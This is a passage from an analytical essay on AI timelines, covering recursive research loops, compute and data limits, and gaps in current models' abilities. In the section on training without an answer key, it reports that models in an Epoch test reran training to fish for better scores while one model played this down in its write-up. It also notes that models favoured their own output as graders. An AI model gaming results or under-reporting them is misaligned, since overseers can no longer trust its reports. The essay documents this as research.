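- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportion by which one more index point increases a company's effective research effort, and it is the hardest to measure.

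The loop sustains itself if the third number is at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. At that threshold, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles the research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time.

One of the two ways to estimate the third number is to multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI by a factor that compares the value of smarter AIs with the value of more of them. Older studies put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3, but nobody outside the companies knows the budget share. If that share is 10 percent, the strength of the loop is between 0.1 and 0.2, and it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which is the range Naam gives.

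The other way is to use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. From these, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each index point has increased research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, so it would need to be only 1.7 times stronger.

METR's result helps choose between these estimates. A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress while staff and chips keep growing, because each improvement leads to another, smaller one. The total follows the same formula as the neutrons in Fermi's reactor below the critical point, 1/(1 − strength):

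| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

If AI accounts for 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. That implies a feedback loop with a strength of about 0.4, which would need to be about two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. METR's 1.4-fold estimate for all developers implies a strength of about 0.2, so the loop would need to be more than four times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, and Anthropic's internal scores are now evidence against that. But his main conclusion still holds, because we should expect a doubled pace from a loop that is too weak to sustain itself.

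This calculation could be too reassuring for two reasons. Progress takes time to reach the pace in the table, so a loop that has only just begun to have an effect may be stronger than it looks. The loop's strength can also change. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and says he could be the next to do so.

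### Experiments that thinking can't replace

An AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person still has to wait for its experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its models, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed supply must divide it between running them and running their experiments.

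How much this limits the loop depends on whether better thinking can replace computing power. This table shows the pace of discovery under four assumptions, if research labour increases and experimental compute stays the same. Each assumption gives the two equal importance at the start:

| Increase in labour | Labour easily replaces compute | Labour partly replaces compute | Labour is a poor replacement | Labour can't replace compute |
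|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | No change |
| 100 times | 50 times | 10 times | 1.98 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 32 times | 1.998 times | No change |

Cotra's square root corresponds to the second assumption. Under the third, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the pace, so the loop would soon stop speeding up research.

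In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to test which assumption is right by studying how AI research responds when the relative price of labour and compute changes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is the quality of the data. Another is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the largest models do. If a small model is a good enough test of a new idea, a company's growing stock of chips lets it run more experiments every year, but if the test has to be near full size, the added chips go into larger experiments instead of more of them.

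METR's findings count somewhat against the most pessimistic assumption, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic's staff work about 12 times as fast and algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, the result falls between what the second and third assumptions predict. But both figures are very uncertain, and the gap between the two predictions becomes enormous as labour increases further.

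Davidson and Daniel Eth accept that limited compute and long training runs would slow the loop but doubt they would stop it. Better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so Forethought expects AI to shorten both as it improves. If a company doubles the efficiency of its training software, it can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, or finish a three-month training run in six weeks.

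This reply works well if small experiments are informative. If researchers must test ideas on models as capable as the best ones, the company may use its extra efficiency to train a more capable model and still have time for only one run. Automated researchers could also save compute by, for example, stopping a hopeless experiment early or finding a mistake in the code before the run starts. These savings have a limit, because even researchers who chose experiments perfectly would still have to run some. Each trip round the loop would then still take well above zero time, and Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite in that case.

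### Ideas, scale and data

Some improvements appear only in large models, which makes them harder to discover on a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that pretraining algorithms improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. At the slower rate, efficiency doubles in about 20 months, compared with nine at the faster one. If the difference comes from growth in compute, a company that has automated its research but can't get more chips would start from the slower rate.

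The remaining ideas also get harder to find, whatever the size of the model. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort had to triple every year for algorithms to improve threefold a year. For algorithms to improve twice as fast, or ninefold a year, effort has to grow ninefold a year. Hiring and new chips still provide only a threefold increase, so AI has to multiply the company's research effort by three in the first year, nine in the second and 27 in the third to keep up the doubled pace. So even if AI helps researchers more each year, that doesn't by itself imply that progress is accelerating, because part of the help only makes up for the easy ideas that earlier research has used up.

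AI may also be much better at improving some parts of training than others, which could produce a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computation in that process, the total only halves. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these bursts "growth spurts" and expect them where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster. They think designing better kinds of network would benefit less, because testing a new design takes many resources.

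A burst of this kind could look just like the start of an explosion. METR's twofold estimate covers the company's overall progress, and its figures for individual stages of training are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains come from all parts of the process or from a few easy ones.

Better algorithms may not help much if a model lacks the right data. In a study of pretraining from 2019 to 2026, Patel and the student Jerry Han found that better data explained more of the improvement than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating artificial text. AI could probably do this work, since it requires skill in machine learning rather than expertise in the subject of the text. That is a good sign for AI speeding up AI research, but the study covered pretraining on public datasets and doesn't show that AI could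 generate a record of how an experienced manager or surgeon makes decisions.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Within days of the report, Mowshowitz concluded that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast assumes that the hardest parts of research will be automated as steadily as the easier ones.

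Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He changed his mind mostly because of the progress in mathematics and the comparison with AI research, with METR's findings as supporting evidence.

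Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 percent. Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, which is high given his 2025 estimate that AI wouldn't be able to do everything a remote worker does until around 2045. These are personal judgments, and METR's published figures are compatible with both. Erdil's lower number fits his long-standing view that much past progress in AI software came from having more chips for experiments, which automated researchers can't provide just by thinking.

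## Abilities that current systems may lack

If AGI needs something today's methods can't supply, automated researchers could make those methods far more efficient without reaching AGI. This objection would matter more to the incremental path than any shortage of chips or money. Critics who raise it disagree about what is missing.

### What LeCun, Chollet and Sutton think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems that have one. He bases his argument partly on a comparison between the data children receive and the data used to train language models. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second.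 That makes roughly 10^14 bytes of visual data, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. His own systems take part of a video as input and predict an abstract summary of the rest rather than every pixel, because nobody could foresee details such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill itself. A program trained on millions of chess games can play very well without being intelligent in this sense. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

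Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, not what happens as a result of its own actions. In his view, it has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether it was right. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code partly answers this objection, since a program's failure is a consequence of the model's own choices. But that learning stops when the company releases the model, and Sutton wants it to go on indefinitely.

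Many researchers have expressed similar doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The respondents were asked only about scaling. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, connected models to tools and memory, and run them in groups. The respondents could therefore be right that scaling up a 2025 model would never have produced AGI, and gradualists could also be right that a series of such additions will. Opinion at the leading companies has shifted. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the likely design of human-level AGI as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)".

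### Learning after training ends

Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience without losing earlier skills. A new employee gets better at the job this way for years, but a language model's adjustable numbers stop changing when training ends. After a thousand days of use at an insurance company, the model can still draw only on its original training and the text it receives with each request.

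Developers could keep training the model on its own work, but this can destroy what it has already learned, because the same numbers in the model serve many purposes. For example, a network might have only two numbers, a = 4 and b = 6, with an old skill that works whenever a + b = 10 and a new skill that works only if a = 7. Training on the new skill raises a to 7 and leaves b alone, so the sum becomes 13 and the old skill is lost. Lowering b to 3 would have saved both skills, but nothing in the training pushes b down unless the data also includes examples of the old skill.

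Mixing old examples with the new ones works, but it makes every update take a lot of computation. Another remedy leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on for each customer or task. In 2025, Google researchers proposed a more ambitious remedy called Nested Learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly.

Most products instead have the model write notes on what it has learned, which software gives back to it later. Chan and colleagues put a researcher's day of work at about 500,000 word fragments. At that rate, two days fill the memory of a model that can read a million fragments at once, and anything older survives only as a summary. It is also much easier to write down that a certain garage inflates its bills than how an experienced clerk senses that a claim is false.

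Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test of learning from experience in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. There was little evidence that they learned from one attempt to the next.

Better memory can make a very large difference within a single task, however, as the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 show. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison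 for the next generation, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an earlier score:

| Model | Games | Standard set-up | Reasoning and summaries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the memory settings required no retraining, so much of the apparent lack of ability was due to missing software. However, the settings were not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra was far better than GPT-5.5 even without them. A stronger model combined with an ordinary addition got nearly the maximum score. Private reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The summaries of earlier play probably matter a good deal too.

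This is good evidence that adapting to a new situation doesn't need a new paradigm, but weaker evidence about continual learning. What Astra learned about a game fit in its working memory, and its network did not change. An employee has to carry lessons across months of different tasks, which is closer to what the board-game test measures. That test's July results predate Astra, so a newer model might do better.

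### Learning from few examples

A child hears or reads roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments, about 10,000 times as much text, and newer models use more. Training needs so many examples partly because each one changes the network only slightly, which keeps a single unusual example from disrupting what the network has learned from the others.

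A pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A person learning a new game also draws on earlier learning, from childhood and in a sense from evolution. Chollet asks how the two compare on a task that is new to both.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to measure how many actions people need to complete each level of its games. When its reasoning was kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, it called Astra's results a "step-function change". However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

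AI compares less favorably with people in more complicated games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Astra wins 35 percent of runs at the hardest difficulty of Slay the Spire 2, a strategy game released this year, while top human players win about 95 percent. Those players are unusually good and well practiced, so the gap doesn't show that an ordinary person would learn faster than Astra.

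Office work often follows rules that nobody can state, which makes it hard for AI systems to learn. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and asked for a new chart. Claude Fable 5.1's chart had too much information to read easily, while Epoch's own designer made a simple, clear one. Current models seem much better at working out a rule that can be stated, such as that a red block opens a door, than at absorbing an organisation's taste.

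### Reliability

An AI can have an ability but fail to use it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test's 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models, without tools, and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

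| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Right all 16 times, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when a model has to be right every time. A company that wants to hand over a task completely cares about the second gap.

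Nearly every model could solve at least one question in every family, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, so the failures don't look like a missing ability in the usual sense. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

By contrast, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is right 97.8 percent of the time on one try, and right on all four tries for 97.5 percent of questions. Almost all its errors are therefore on a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Running it several times and taking the most common answer, a standard remedy for unreliable models, would hardly help.

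People are not perfectly reliable either. Four people attempted the original question in each family, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the questions that at least three of them solved. Even on these questions, individual human answers were right 90.8 percent of the time, lower than the single-try score of 12 of the 18 models. If human errors are random, a person would answer all four questions in a family correctly 68 percent of the time (0.908^4), and 16 in a row even less often. The selection also puts the models at a disadvantage, because a question was included only if at least one earlier model got it wrong.

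The results therefore show that models fail where nobody expects it, but not that people are more reliable overall. In 8 percent of wrong answers, for instance, the model solved a familiar riddle without noticing that a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. An employer can check a clerk's work where mistakes are likely, but it is harder to know where to check a model's.

### Visual perception

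About 73 percent of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading a picture, most often by miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. Models were least accurate on the visual questions, where people were most accurate. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions that people can easily answer by looking, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

A typical model converts an image into lists of numbers, then reasons about them largely in words. If the conversion doesn't preserve which key in a bunch overlaps which, further reasoning can't recover that information. Consistent with this explanation, when Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-in-a-row score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on vision questions.

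Ordinary remedies include letting a model use tools to enlarge part of a picture and training it on generated pictures whose contents developers know exactly. A program that draws 17 mugs can record 17 as the right answer, so it can produce millions of training questions at little cost.

Vision is also improving fast. The score on visual questions rose from 30.5 to 62.4 percent between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and from 73.9 to 90.2 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Of all the proposed gaps, this one looks the least likely to need a new paradigm. However, LeCun's concern extends beyond still pictures. A model can count the mugs in a stack without being able to predict what will happen if someone pulls out the bottom one.

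### Forming new concepts

Language models learn from what people have written, so critics suspect that they can only recombine human ideas. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing this by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI describe a small test of whether AI could match a recent human invention that it had never read about. The invention was a training method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, without internet access, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

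Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have achieved that gain by copying older methods.

Newer models fell short of the human paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. They didn't have to think of the idea, so carrying it out must be a large part of the difficulty. The comparison is also a hard test for the models, because the human method worked and most ideas that researchers try do not. A randomly chosen human team might not have matched those results with three thousand chip-hours either.

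The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can contribute something that generations of mathematicians failed to find. But the question was already 167 years old, so the proof doesn't resolve Ord's doubt about whether AI can ask powerful new questions. The line between inventing a concept and recombining old ones may not be sharp, since the transformer's inventors built it around attention, an existing idea.

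### Judging what is worth doing

Epoch AI has tested judgment more directly than most by giving models tasks from its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Epoch's staff then graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

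The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since somebody has to find and fix the other 35 percent. They also warn against reading the score as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows that it lacked a careful researcher's suspicion of its own set-up. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

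In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's score rose by 17 points in about a month, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what such models can do. But this is only one series of models, and GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor.

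Paid freelance work shows a similar pattern from a lower starting point. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human judges compare AI and professional versions of projects such as architectural drawings and animations. The share of projects on which AI did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5 percent when the test came out to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, partly because the newer models had better supporting software.

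In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* shows that simple errors haven't disappeared, but Mollick is probably right that they now matter less in professional work than poor judgment does.

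### Training without an answer key

Models' judgment may be improving more slowly than their mathematical ability because of how they learn. Reinforcement learning needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can supply that signal millions of times a day. Nobody can do this for business strategies, because the results may take five years to arrive and even then depend partly on luck. Work beyond human ability poses a further problem, because no person can say which answer is right.

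Developers can have another AI grade the work, but small grading errors do the most damage on the hardest tasks. Suppose the grader accepts 90 percent of good work and mistakenly accepts 5 percent of bad work. For every 1,000 attempts:

| Share of attempts that are good | Good attempts rewarded | Bad attempts rewarded | Share of rewards that go to good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
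| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

A grader that sometimes accepts bad work is good enough for training a model that is already competent. But when good work is rare, most of the rewards go to work that only looks good, and training teaches the model to produce more of it. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof doesn't have this problem, however rare the successes are.

AI graders do well when they have an answer key. Kelly and colleagues used one to mark *Humanity's First Exam*, and a second model found that only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong might have deserved credit. Without an answer key, AI graders do much worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of research papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model that graded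 itself would reinforce its own faults.

Reading only the finished work can mislead any grader. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes a study of 135 papers written by AI. Of these, 114 had integrity defects, and none met all the criteria scientists had set. In Epoch's invention test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 privately described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

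Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem, such as replacing a vague judgment with a detailed list of requirements, as Epoch did. Checking each item is easier than judging overall quality, but this method works only to the extent that experts can put their standards into words.

Another, known as debate, has two AIs argue about a complicated claim in front of a human judge. Suppose the claim rests on 1,000 steps. The AI disputing it says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single step that the judge can check. Debate could let humans supervise work that nobody could review as a whole. It helps less with questions such as whether a research topic is interesting, because these don't break down into steps.

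Sutton and David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, favour learning from real outcomes. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* suggests that an AI could learn from signals such as sales, examination results or a user's heart rate. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so this approach could in principle take AI beyond human ability. But the feedback is slow and noisy, and a model that maximises sales may learn to deceive customers. Simulations would give faster feedback if developers could make them realistic enough.

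Finally, skill at tasks whose answers can be checked may carry over to other tasks. A model that learns to recheck its first answer in mathematics might also recheck a research plan. The rise in Fable's scores at Epoch is consistent with this, but outsiders don't know how Anthropic trained the model, so the rise could equally reflect training on similar office work.

### Earlier abilities that seemed out of reach

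Predictions that neural networks can never do a certain thing have often been wrong. In a 2022 interview, LeCun predicted that no model trained only on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly answer what happens to the object.

Chollet's first ARC test stayed hard for AI longer. Two people who tried its private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), while GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored over 75 percent. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* still described ARC tasks in general as hard for AI and easy for people. ARC-AGI-3 came later, and the best scores on it rose from under 1 percent in the spring to nearly 100 percent in the autumn. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a staff member recalls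 that tasks chosen for their difficulty had suddenly become easy at least twice before coding agents began to work well in 2026.

Whether these abilities arrived incrementally depends on what counts as incremental. The main advance behind o3 was using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer, which some people would call a new paradigm. But it kept the transformer and pretraining, and companies added it to their existing models within months. If the remaining gaps close in the same way, developers won't have to start again, even if critics are right that something was missing. Even a more fundamental idea might take effect gradually.

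This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain that current methods can't do something, but a weaker reason to expect every gap to close. Most of the abilities that systems gained were ones that somebody had turned into a test with right answers, which reinforcement learning also requires. Continual learning on the job and good judgment have no comparable test, and few workplaces keep records that would help train systems in these abilities.

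AI systems can already do some ordinary work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. An editor can judge a basic chart at a glance, but finding out whether an experiment was worth running takes much longer.

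## Limits of data, chips, power and money

Even if current methods can produce every ability AGI needs, developers could run short of the text, chips, electricity or money needed to keep improving their models. Each generation of models has used more of all four than the one before, and developers cannot keep increasing any of them at recent rates indefinitely. How much a shortage would delay AGI depends on when the shortage comes and how close AI is to AGI by then.

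### How much text is left

Training sets have grown much faster than the supply of human-written text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimated that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers would reach that point slightly earlier if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheaper to run.

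Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* compares the largest known training sets of the time, which held about 15 trillion word fragments, with the indexed web, which held about 500 trillion, or roughly 30 times as many. The Chinchilla researchers advised increasing model size and data in proportion, so a developer who used the whole web would also make the model 30 times larger and need 900 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach that level in about five years and run out of new web text in 2029.

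The Chinchilla formula also gives a rough estimate of what developers would lose. The part of the error that comes from limited data is 410.7 / D^0.28, where D is the number of text fragments. This is about 0.084 with 15 trillion fragments and about 0.031 with 500 trillion. Using the rest of the web could therefore remove nearly two thirds of this error, and further text could remove at most the remaining 0.031. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of the unused text, because the formula treats all text as equally good and developers have had strong reason to use the best text first.

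Pictures and video could nearly double the available data. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and treats each image or second of video as equivalent to about 22 word fragments. But little research has tested whether training on more video makes a model better at anything except video. Copyright is unlikely to reduce the total much, though it may keep developers from using books and newspapers, which are among the best-edited sources.

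### Training on a model's own output

Developers can use models to generate as much text as they want, but training on it can make the next model worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each language model is trained on the previous one's output, the models first lose the rare cases in the original data and eventually produce nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

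It happens because a model's output is only a sample of what the model has learned. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model learns only from 1,000 documents written by the previous model. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 1,000 documents mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it. After ten rounds, the chance that the documents no longer mention the disease is about 84 percent.

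Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that collapse depends on throwing the original data away. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's output replaced the earlier data. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the error was at most about 1.6 times its first-round value, however many rounds there were. Developers have no reason to delete the human text they already have, so the severe form of collapse is easy to avoid.

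Keeping the old data prevents harm, but the next model learns something new only if someone sorts good output from bad. Benjamin Todd's *The Case for AGI by 2030* gives the example of asking a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems and training the next model only on the solutions that reached the right answer. The answer key adds information that the first model didn't have, so the process isn't circular. The resulting data may even be better than the web's, since it contains complete chains of reasoning known to reach the right answer.

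Generating training data takes compute. Epoch AI estimated, very tentatively, that producing enough good text for a larger model would take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total. DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to simulate games for AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, as to train the network. A developer who runs out of text can therefore often continue by generating more, but needs more chips to do so.

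### Practice environments

Much of the training signal now comes from environments that people build for models to practise in. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a month of invoices, an instruction to find every duplicate payment and a hidden test of the result. Genewein and colleagues think training models on their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly.

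Realistic tasks with trustworthy tests then replace text as the scarce input. For an accounting task, somebody has to write the invoices, hide duplicates among them and make sure the model can't pass by cheating. That is manageable, but it is much harder to build a task that tests how well a model decides which product a company should develop next.

The evidence from 2026 fits this account. Villalobos and colleagues' range of dates began that year, yet METR's time horizons for tasks that a computer can score grew faster than ever. Models did much worse on work without an answer key. A shortage of data may therefore appear as a growing gap in performance between these two kinds of work, and a general index of capability could keep rising while the gap grows.

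### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 study also asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 calculations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
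| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within the run | 150,000 to 5 million times |

The delays arise because each training update has to wait for the previous one, and larger networks take longer to update. The distance between data centres adds relatively little delay. Epoch AI considered data centres across the United States joined by 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, where signals would need about 0.11 seconds per update. That allows some 240 million updates in 300 days, which is more than enough.

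Epoch AI concluded that the 10,000-fold increase was probably feasible and expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. So far, training compute is on schedule, and Epoch AI now estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. The 2030 figure is 400 times larger, and developers would reach it in late 2029 if compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025. However, the leading companies publish little about their training runs, so outsiders can't tell whether the runs of 2026 kept pace.

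### Chips and memory

Epoch AI measures the supply of AI chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. According to the 2024 study, the 2030 training run would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. One company could probably get only about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to total roughly 100 million.

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than this requires. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the total had tripled in a year. If it keeps tripling every year, it will pass 100 million in 2027, three years earlier than needed.

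The supply of computing power may not keep tripling. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. The main bottlenecks in 2024 were fast memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. Memory makers had already sold nearly everything they could produce until 2026. TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024 and planned to add 60 percent a year through 2026, but new plants need complex equipment and specially trained staff.

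Manufacturers can still expand quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and the rest of the gain came from more powerful chips.

Demand has grown faster still. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked server capacity. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for training or experiments, so commercial success can slow research in the short run, even though it pays for more chips later. Better software and chip designs have helped the world's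 capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have partly avoided the limits on the whole industry by taking a larger share of its chips. At the end of 2025, they used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation. If they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. So at some point between about 2028 and 2030, they could expand only as fast as the chip factories do.

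### Electricity and building time

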